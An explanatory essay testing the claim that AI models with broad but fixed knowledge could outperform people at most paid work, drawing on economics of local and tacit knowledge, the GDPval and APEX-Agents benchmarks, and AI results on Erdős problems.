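# Can broad but fixed knowledge make AI systems better than people at most paid work?

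## The claim and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce writing, code and analysis, first from an enormous body of text and then from practice problems. Training then stops, and using the released model does not change it, whereas a person who takes a job keeps learning it for months or years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested that this difference may matter less than it seems in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He observed that a model knows more than he does about samurai history, baseball and electronics, and said that this breadth alone "may get us to the point where the models are better at everything".

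Amodei was responding to Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history. Patel had just suggested that new employees become valuable by learning the job over their first months, and that a system unable to do this would change the world less than Amodei expects.

### The argument and two weaker ones

Amodei's argument, which is scattered through the interview, starts with the breadth of training data. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow range of fiction, and models of that period did poorly on other kinds of text. When developers moved to a broad scrape of the web for GPT-2, models began to generalise, meaning that they could handle material unlike anything they had seen. For example, a model given a list of house sizes and prices would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks that training by trial and reward is now following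 the same path, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and that its purpose is general ability rather than coverage of every skill. A model keeps what it learns this way. The result is a system that knows something useful about almost every field, which no person does, and Amodei goes from this to the claim that such a system would be "better at everything".

That last step is doubtful. Breadth is the number of fields a worker or a model knows something useful about. Depth is how well it performs within one field, up to the standard of a practised specialist. Amodei is not paid for his knowledge of baseball or electronics, so a model that knows more than he does about both would still have to match the baseball scout and the circuit designer at their own work. Knowing about more fields does not by itself make a model as good at scouting as the scout.

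So the argument needs another premise, and at least three would work. Training might produce depth as well as breadth, which would make the model a specialist in every field. Knowledge of neighbouring fields might be useful enough within a single field to make up for missing depth. Or what specialists learn on the job might not be very valuable. Each premise could be true for some work and false for other work, so testing them requires looking at particular kinds of work.

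Amodei finds it puzzling that models need trillions of words to learn what people learn from far fewer. He suggests that the main phase of training lies somewhere between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. If he is right, a model starts a job with much more knowledge than any new employee but is less able to add to it.

In the same answer, Amodei made two further claims that are easier to defend. One is that static knowledge (everything a model has learned by the time of its release) and in-context learning may together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", or at least for a large fraction of it. In-context learning is a model's use of the information in front of it to do better, without any change to the model itself. Amodei described it as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and noted that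 a million words would take him days or weeks to read.

Amodei's other claim is that existing methods are enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. This could be true even if people remained better at most jobs, because a product can earn a great deal by being cheap or by being very good at a few valuable things. Strong sales are therefore poor evidence for the claim about breadth. Amodei also sees a good chance that the industry will solve continual learning within a year or two. The dispute is over whether AI systems need it to become better than people at most paid work.

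### What training leaves in a model

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each of its artificial neurons affects others. They start random, and training adjusts them until the model responds usefully. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on continual learning, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights. Two kinds of training shape the weights. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each error changes the weights slightly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers finish both before release, so a customer who later tells the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

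How much scored practice (reinforcement learning) can add depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied the number of hard problems in a model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning added little where pretraining had already covered the material well, and most where the model had partly learned it. When problems of seven to ten operations made up 20% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning raised success on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) brings together related findings. Yuan and colleagues distinguished having elementary skills from being able to combine them, and found that reinforcement learning can teach combinations new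 to the model. Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable on mathematics problems it already knew how to solve, while weak planning still limited its performance on unfamiliar ones.

If the same pattern holds for paid work, a released model can do a trade well when the knowledge and skills that trade requires appeared somewhere in its training data. The web has plenty of material on contract law but little, if any, on how a particular haulage company settles disputes with its drivers.

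Knowing about a trade differs from practising it. Psychologists call knowledge of facts and instructions declarative, and knowledge of how to act on them procedural. *Think with Skills* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who memorises medicine and then learns in the clinic to use it on real patients. The paper is about AI agents (models that use tools and take a series of actions) given written expert guidance. This guidance can raise their success substantially, but the benefit varies widely between tasks, and an agent with the right instructions may still carry them out wrongly.

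Other experimenters have measured this gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B, a Google model, on repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The model had to apply a standard rule that scores each option by its payoff so far, plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried, and then pick the option with the highest score. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, yet it could still fail to pick the option it had scored highest. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports a starker case from a game in which rival sellers compete over locations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time and carried one out once in 135 judgments. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. In one version of the set-up, it described the correct action only 25.9% of the time but acted correctly equally often.

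These models are small and no longer new, and the improvement from one to the next suggests that the gap is not permanent. The results are still a reason to be careful about method, because an accountancy exam measures a model's declarative knowledge and so does not directly test Amodei's claim, which is about doing the accounts.

### Four conditions

The meaning of a good result depends on how much help the model has with the task, so the table separates four conditions.

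| Condition | What the model works from | Does the strict claim allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Its static knowledge and a statement of the task | Yes |
| Supplied context | In addition, materials given for the task | Only materials that make up the task itself |
| Carried notes | In addition, records kept from earlier tasks | No |
| Updated weights | Weights that experience has changed since release | No |

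The strict claim, taken from Amodei's remark about breadth "alone", is that a model should need no help beyond its weights. Read literally, this would rule out nearly all work, because nobody can review a contract without seeing it. A sensible test would therefore allow material to work on, such as the contract, but not material to learn from. If the model is also given five years of the firm's earlier reviews so that it can pick up the house style, it can learn in context, and a success that depends on those reviews supports Amodei's weaker claim.

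All supplied context has to pass through the context window, the text a model can process at one time. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Transformer. Patel said users report that models make worse use of very long contexts. Amodei replied that this is an engineering problem, because quality may suffer when a developer trains a model on short texts and then serves it with long ones.

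Current products imitate memory with carried notes. Claude stores information from past conversations in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Notes don't change the model's weights, but they count as adaptation, which means getting better at a particular job from what happens while doing it, because they come from doing the job. If a model succeeded with its notes and failed without them, that would support the view that continual learning is unnecessary, but it would also be evidence against the idea that breadth is enough.

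Changing the weights is harder, because new learning tends to overwrite old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A popular workaround, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights in place and trains a small number of extra ones. It suits small adjustments better than new skills. Companies also release new models with different weights, but these have learned from more data in general, not from working for a particular customer.

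### What would count as general superiority

General superiority means doing most kinds of paid work at least as well as the people who now do them. This standard is easier to test than "better at everything", which is too vague. Physical work counts against a language model under this standard, but a model fails at roofing because it has no body, which tells us nothing about how broad its knowledge is or how well it adapts. Comparisons are more informative for work that a person could do at a computer.

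A test can compare AI with people on tasks or on whole jobs. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work, divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks, including 17 for software developers. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in 46.6% of occupations, the models available at the time could considerably speed up at least half of the tasks. The figure is rough because a language model played the part of the worker, and the paper cautions that saving time guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses. Apart from inherent limits such as the models' lack of a body, the main obstacles to further time savings were private data and companies' proprietary systems.

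Amodei makes the same distinction about programming. He told Patel that a model that writes 90% of the lines of code has not done 90% of an engineer's tasks, and that even a model that did all of today's tasks would leave engineers with new ones. A job also includes deciding which task to do next and noticing when a planned task is the wrong one. The claim that AI systems are better than people at most paid work has to cover these parts of the job too, so task results are evidence for it only when the tasks are a fair sample of the job.

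The choice of which workers to compare the model with matters as much. A newcomer is a competent worker who is new to the job. An incumbent has been in the job long enough to gain local knowledge, which is knowledge specific to one employer, client or project, such as its habits, history and preferences. An employer filling a vacancy compares the model with a newcomer, while an employer considering replacing someone compares it with an incumbent. General superiority refers to the people who now do the work, so the model should be compared with incumbents. A model that beats only newcomers might still take over jobs as people leave them, but the employer would then give up any improvement a newcomer would have made after a year.

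Then there is cost. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers gave the same tasks to people and to AI agents, and the agents needed about 88% less time. The people charged $24.79 per task on average. Agents built on two models of the day cost $0.94 and $2.39. Savings on that scale count for little if the work is not good enough, and checking it takes human time. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) turns this into a condition. Take a task that a person does in one hour at wage w. The firm gives it to AI when

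pk/γ + wv ≤ w

where k is the computing needed for an acceptable result, retries included, p is the price of computing, γ is the efficiency of the AI, and v is the human time, in hours, spent on review and correction. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, v equals 1 and the AI loses the task even if computing costs almost nothing. Cost can pull the other way too, because a cheap model may take work that it does somewhat worse. General superiority is a claim about quality, and price should stay out of it.

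Being better at a task also does not settle who performs it. Suppose that in an hour a model can draft ten contracts or twenty newsletters, and a person can draft one contract or ten newsletters. The model is better at both, but in the time it takes to draft a newsletter it could draft half a contract, while the person could draft only a tenth of one. As long as computing is scarce, it therefore makes sense to leave newsletters to the person. This principle is called comparative advantage, and an Econlib article on AI traces it to David Ricardo in 1817. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used it to argue that people will still have jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* accepts the principle but disputes Smith's extension of it to AI that is better than people at everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that people might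 keep some work in such an economy, at wages that converge to the value of the computing required to replace them. The principle can also fail inside a single workflow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that when AI runs several steps in a row, it may be cheapest to let it run a step that a person does better, because handing the work to the person and back would add costs. Employment figures therefore cannot show whether models are better workers, and testing that requires comparing the work directly.

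### Knowledge that stays on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) used the value of local knowledge to argue against central planning. He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said they would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He thought people forget how much there is to learn in any occupation after theoretical training. A shipper, for example, makes a living by filling space on tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty, and an estate agent by knowing which opportunities exist this week. Hayek argued that statistics leave out such details, so planners never receive them and have to leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot".

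A released model is in roughly the position of Hayek's experts, with one difference that helps Amodei's weaker claim. Hayek's planner worked in a single office from aggregate figures, whereas a company can put a copy of the model at every desk and let it read the files. Patel himself remarked that an AI can get through a firm's whole message archive in minutes. The person already in the job is left with an advantage in local knowledge that nobody writes down or that goes out of date before anyone could record it.

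Some knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts with a cyclist who can keep his balance but cannot explain how. His next example is medicine, where a textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use the list until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, and their judgement keeps improving with practice long afterwards. A teacher's instructions always leave out something that pupils have to work out for themselves.

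Like people, models can acquire tacit knowledge from examples. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it recognises sarcasm, for instance. With enough recorded cases, a model may be able to learn much of what a diagnostician recognises but cannot explain. Polanyi's point applies more strongly where the cases are few and nobody recorded them, as with one client's tastes or one team's temperament.

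Economists still describe how local a worker's experience is with the distinction that Becker (1962) drew, in *Investment in Human Capital*, between general and specific training. General training is useful in many firms. A machinist trained by the army can work in a steel or an aircraft company, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practise at another. The later book version calls training specific if it raises a worker's output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. One example is the effort firms put into familiarising new employees with the organisation. Becker also explained why specific training ties the worker and the firm together. If a worker who has it quits, the firm can hire a replacement at the same wage, but the replacement produces less until the firm has paid for the training again.

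He adds that much on-the-job training is partly general and partly specific. Measured gains from experience can therefore include both. If doctors work a third faster after a year on a ward, part of the gain is medical skill that a model may already have from its training, and part is knowing how this ward does things, which no public text contains. The whole gain is an advantage over newcomers, but only the ward-specific part is in principle out of reach of static knowledge.

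### A break-even rule

A little algebra shows how good a model has to be. Let g_h be what a newcomer produces in a given time with general skills alone, and e the proportional gain from experience, so that an incumbent produces g_h(1 + e). Let g_m be what the model produces from its weights, and c the proportional gain from supplied context, so that with the files in front of it the model produces g_m(1 + c). The model comes out ahead when

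g_m / g_h > (1 + e) / (1 + c)

In an invented example, experience adds half to a newcomer's output, so e is 0.5. A model without supplied context then has to be more than 1.5 times as productive as the newcomer to beat the incumbent. If supplied files raise the model's output by a quarter, c is 0.25 and the requirement falls to 1.2 times. Under the strict claim, c is zero, so the model's broad knowledge alone has to make up for all of e. When the model is compared with a newcomer, e is zero and any lead is enough.

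The rule works only if output is measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful, such as customers served per hour or pages that an editor accepts. If judges prefer one model's work to its rival's 60% of the time, that doesn't mean the model is 1.5 times as productive. The rule also uses a fixed value for e, although experience accumulates and loses some of its value whenever the client or the software changes. Finally, the rule uses averages, which can hide differences in risk. A bookkeeper who is a little slow may have the same average output as one who is quick but once a year pays the wrong supplier a large sum, and most employers would care which one they hired.

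It fails when the work cannot be done without local knowledge. Hayek's estate agent is an example, since an agent who does not know what is for sale this week sells nothing, however well they know property law. Without that knowledge the model's output is zero, so there is no g_m to multiply, and no amount of breadth will help. Supplying the context would then make output possible rather than raise it by a percentage.

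Assignments with e close to zero are at the other end. They are self-contained, and any competent professional could finish one in a day from the documents provided. AI systems with broad but fixed knowledge have their best chance of outperforming people on this kind of work.

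## GDPval: a day's professional work with all the information supplied

OpenAI built a test from self-contained assignments of this kind and released it in autumn 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and order clerks. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. To score a model, people who work in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer.

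### How the tasks were made

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, it chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighting each task by relevance, importance and frequency. People in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The list excludes jobs such as roofer and home health aide, which suits a test of knowledge, but paid work includes many more kinds of job than these 44.

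The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Each turned a piece of work typical of their career into a request, usually with reference files, and supplied the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. At least three reviewers checked every task. A reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the materials provided.

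This check largely determines what GDPval measures. A task that depended on knowing a particular client or office would fail review, because an outsider could not complete it. The tasks that passed are therefore ones for which e, the gain from experience in a particular job, is close to zero, though years in the trade still help with them.

### A stage plot for a touring band

One of the public tasks is for an audio technician on tour with a five-piece band. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, shows the full request on its web page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The technician has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan for the venues that shows where the musicians stand and what equipment they need. Both main singers listen through earphones but also want a wedge, a loudspeaker on the floor in front of them. The drummer sings too, doesn't use earphones, and wants a wedge at the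 ten o'clock position that plays both main singers' voices. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box, a small device that connects an instrument to the sound system. The plan must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, lists of inputs and outputs, and wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

This task requires some knowledge of the trade. Stage right is the performers' right, so it is on the left of the page in this plan, and the order counterclockwise from there is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar and drums. A model that took stage right to mean the right of the page would reverse the band's layout. The request doesn't explain the term, so the model has to know it from training or look it up.

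The rest is about this band. A technician would normally learn over weeks on the road that the singers want floor monitors as well as earphones, or that the bass player likes to have a microphone for banter. Here the request includes all of this, so a model with no prior information about the band starts with the local knowledge the job requires.

Another expert in the occupation then reads the request and the unlabelled plans, ranks the plans and justifies the ranking in writing. In the original study, each model attempted each of 220 public tasks three times and three graders judged every attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

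Blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0. They defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two graders chose the winner by tossing coins.

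### From 48% to 85%

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the professional's or better, so they preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a top score of 74% as of February 2026, which GPT-5.2 Pro achieved with 60% wins and 14% ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If those figures are right, graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons.

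The scores may overstate the rise a little. OpenAI published the later scores for its own models, and Brand and Burnham note that it is unclear how many judges took part in the evaluations after the first. They also found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Developers have also had access to the 220 public tasks since launch, so later models may have been trained on them or on similar material. Hindsight on 5% of the tasks could explain only a small part of the 37-point increase, but the effect of training on the public tasks is harder to estimate.

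The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, a news report on the launch, suggests that neat layout may also sway graders even when the content is no better, since models did much better on PDFs and spreadsheets than on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the work itself could also explain the difference. In any case, layout is part of the job when, for example, a venue's crew needs to read a stage plot at a glance.

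A model's working habits can also affect its score. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work, for example by converting every page to an image and looking at it. The share of runs in which it visually inspected its output rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions contained nothing about nursing, law or stage plots, so GPT-5 already had the ability to do better and was not using it, much like the small models that described a correct strategy and then failed to carry it out.

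### Ratings without people

In July, OpenAI announced its next family of models in *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The announcement gives the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a rating of 1,747.8 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's own version of the test, but doesn't report a share of wins or ties against professionals.

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Models attempt the same tasks, a judge compares their results in pairs, and the ratings are chosen so that the gaps between them fit the outcomes. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their comparisons:

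1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. If it had chosen 1000 instead, every rating would be 600 points lower and the differences would be the same. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1866, so it should beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. Its lead over the next two models was at most ten points, well within the margin of error. The ratings don't measure whether it would beat a lawyer or a nurse, because the pool contains no human work. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the judge was also a model, Gemini 3 Pro.

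Sol probably does better against professionals than GPT-5.5, which equalled or beat them 85% of the time. In OpenAI's July table, Sol was about 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that it should win roughly four in five comparisons between the two models. But we can't tell from these ratings how much better Sol would do against professionals, or be certain that it would do better at all, since a lawyer might reject Sol's work for reasons that the judge overlooks.

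A newer model doesn't always rate higher, either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about 45 Elo points below Sol on GDPval-AA v2, although Astra was six points ahead on the firm's general index of model ability. A 45-point gap means the judge should prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. In each turn, a model takes a step and sees the result, so a model with fewer turns has less opportunity to open the finished file, notice a table that runs off the page and fix it.

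Artificial Analysis observed the lower rating and the shorter runs together, but did not show that one caused the other. The firm also tests models on projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of source files. On those, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse, which would fit a model that knows more but spends less effort polishing its work. A GDPval-AA rating reflects how a model approaches a task as well as what it knows, and a drop of this size is poor evidence that Astra knows less about the 44 occupations.

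### One model in 44 occupations

The scores against professionals are the best evidence so far for Amodei's claim. A single model with fixed weights did a day's work in dozens of occupations, and experienced practitioners usually rated the result at least as highly as a fellow professional's. No person could do this in so many occupations. A good lawyer would lose nearly every comparison outside the law if asked to write a nursing care plan, edit a film and price an order for medical equipment.

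GDPval supports one of the premises that would complete Amodei's argument, that training produces deep as well as broad knowledge, at least deep enough for tasks of this length. It doesn't test whether knowledge of one field helps in another, because the researchers didn't vary how much a model knew about neighbouring occupations. A model trained mostly on law might do the legal tasks just as well.

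Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly over time, with win rates rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. None of this improvement came from learning on the job, because each model had only the request, the files, its tools and the web to work with. An employer who replaces one model with its successor may therefore get better legal work and better bookkeeping on the same day, even though the new model has no experience at the firm.

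The models had help beyond the knowledge in their weights. Brand and Burnham estimate that more than half of the tasks are research-based and depend on web access. A professional would look things up too, so the comparison is fair, but it tests both broad knowledge and the ability to find more information.

The average also hides differences between occupations. An average of 85% could in principle include six occupations in which the model lost every time. At launch, the best models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to rank models reliably within an occupation. Win rates also varied with task length. They were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

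Rare disasters are easy to miss in a win rate. The researchers asked a second group of experts to rate a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. They rated about 29% of the sample as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so catastrophic results made up a little under 2% of its work. At that rate, a person working at the professionals' pace would produce one about every ten weeks. The experts did not rate the professionals' work on the same scale, so it is unclear how much better people do. Newer models lose far less often.

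Because of such failures, an expert has to check the work. If the model takes time M, the expert needs time R to review the result and redoes the work in time H whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time for a task is

T = M + R + (1 − q)H

where q is the share of results that are good enough. In the original study H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes, while GPT-5 needed only a few minutes. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% as q, T is about 360 minutes, so the work gets done only 1.12 times as fast. If q were 0.85 and the other values stayed the same, it would get done about 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed could not do better than about 3.6 times as long as an expert reviewed everything. Brand and Burnham accordingly expect high scores on such tests to change professional jobs before they replace them, with more of a person's day going to planning, delegating and checking.

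### What the request already contains

Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personally identifiable information or communication between people. Each exclusion has a practical reason, but together they remove much of what separates someone already in the job from a newcomer, and they leave out work like that of Hayek's shipper.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than the work they represent. OpenAI says some of the deliverables are existing pieces of work and others are similar pieces constructed for the test. Experts in the study rated the tasks as highly representative of their occupations, at about 4.5 out of 5 on average. This is good evidence that people do such tasks at work, but weaker evidence about how they are given them. Graders described 89% of the requests as well specified. Many managers write less clear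 requests, and a large part of some jobs is finding out what the manager wants.

In the stage plot task, for example, somebody who knew the band had to write down who sings, who dislikes earphones and what each musician wants to hear. If the band's technician had to write such a request every time, the model would save them from drawing the plot but still depend on their knowledge. Writing one request takes little effort if the plan stays the same all tour. But if the work changes with every client, preparing the context could take up much of the time the model saves, and GDPval doesn't count that preparation time.

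Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The researchers show the drop in a chart but don't state its size in the text. They also used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the scores are not comparable with the main results.

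It is less clear what the experiment shows about models in particular. Some of the missing information was still in the files, and a capable worker should have found it. Other details, such as the format the client had in mind, might have been impossible for anyone to guess. The paper doesn't describe any professionals working from the same short requests, and they might also have done worse. In an office, they would also have asked a question, but GDPval doesn't allow this because the model receives one request and returns one result. This hurts a model when the request is vague, but it also means the model doesn't have to notice when it needs to ask a question or know whom to ask.

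In APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, the model has to find the right material itself. The test has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours, and it mixes the necessary files with many irrelevant ones. In one example that Brand and Burnham describe, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under the EU's privacy law. The folder contains information about the breach and articles on that law, along with files about an unrelated client and the privacy laws of other places. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6, when the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on whole freelance projects. Anthropic has since released several stronger versions of Opus, so the 30% score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

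The irrelevant files cannot explain the whole difference between 30% and 74%. The task writers used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and the test gives models no access to the web. The scoring also differs. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of required facts, without comparing it to a professional's, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that people would have done better on the other 70%. Brand and Burnham suspect that the set-up also held models back by giving them 79 tools to manage, many of which only repackaged ordinary software that the models could probably have used directly.

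A better test of how a messy folder affects performance would run the same tasks twice, once with only the necessary files and once with everything, and would include newcomers and incumbents as well as AI systems. The clutter should affect incumbents least, because they know which client the files belong to and which draft was abandoned. Even this test would cover only knowledge that someone had written down.

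## Research that draws on several fields

GDPval left open whether knowledge of one field helps in another, and such help should matter most in research. A chemist who reads all day still misses most of the chemistry literature and nearly everything that geologists and statisticians publish. A result that would solve a problem in one field can therefore go unnoticed there for years because only people in another field have read it. A model trains on much of the literature in all these fields. A person who has mastered two fields can look for connections between them, while a model with useful knowledge of 100 fields could in principle look for connections between all 4,950 possible pairs.

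### Patel's missing connections

If this argument is right, models should have been making discoveries for years. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes Patel asking a scientist why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

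Perhaps people are worse at connecting facts than the puzzle implies. Millions of people looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift, and breeders selected animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace realised that nature might do something similar. So a person can know all the relevant facts and never connect them. This makes the models' record less surprising, but it also suggests that breadth is worth less than one would expect from the number of pairs.

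Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, blames the way models run. Their weights are frozen, and they compute only when they receive a prompt, which usually concerns one subject. A person, by contrast, may put a problem aside and have the answer occur to them on a walk. Gwern proposes a "daydreaming" loop in which a program repeatedly draws two concepts from memory, one model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, and a second model judges whether the link is worth keeping. Good ideas are added to the memory and can be paired with other concepts later.

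The difficulty is cost, since most pairs produce no discovery. If one attempt costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success costs c/p on average. With invented figures of one cent per attempt and one success in a million, a discovery would cost $10,000, plus the cost of experts' time to read the false alarms. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, suggested that nobody had yet built the software needed to draw ideas out of a model's knowledge, and that few people had tried.

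On both accounts, the model lacks a search procedure, and adding one would not have to change its weights. But Gwern's loop keeps its own results, so it would count as carried notes and go beyond what breadth alone can do.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, doubts that so much knowledge is an advantage. In October 2025 he told Patel that developers should find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", by which he meant its methods of solving problems. According to an extract on Willison's blog (2025), Karpathy found that models kept misunderstanding the code of nanochat, a program he had recently written with an unusual structure, because they remembered too many of the typical ways of writing such programs. If the same thing happens in research, memorised knowledge will do most harm when a project departs from common practice, as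 original work often does.

Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, rejects this. He thinks that a model whose knowledge gets in its way lacks skill in using it, and that he himself would in effect be rather dumb if he were just as clever but knew far less. Karpathy's example is also one programmer's experience with the models of 2025. And a researcher has to know what is usual to spot anomalies, so removing a model's knowledge of common practice could make it worse at spotting them.

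### From old papers to new proofs

Mathematics has produced most of the evidence, much of it from the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found published papers that contained the answers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the main online list of the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

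The model had made good use of its broad knowledge, though it had produced no new mathematics. The answer to an old question may be in a paper on another subject that uses different terminology, so a keyword search will miss it. The searcher has to recognise that a theorem stated in one vocabulary settles a question asked in another. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone and had missed the papers. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of literature search the most immediate use of AI in his field. It is a modest version of the connection Patel was asking for, because other people had already published both the question and its answer.

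A stronger example followed in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture, then about 80 years old, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and related techniques led to solutions to other important problems within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof to *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. This result answers Patel more directly than the other mathematical results do, because the specialists had had decades to make the connection themselves.

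It is often harder to tell how much of a solution is new. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and said that no one had made progress on the main result in any of these problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. A model with very broad knowledge can combine published ideas in a new way, but it can also reuse someone's recent idea without anyone at the company recognising it.

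### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

Announcements of this kind leave out the failures, and often the cost and the amount of human help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test designed to avoid these gaps. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the unsolved problems on his list, favoring those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each had to be one whose solution, if a person had produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance.

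Five models took the test before September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The full Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

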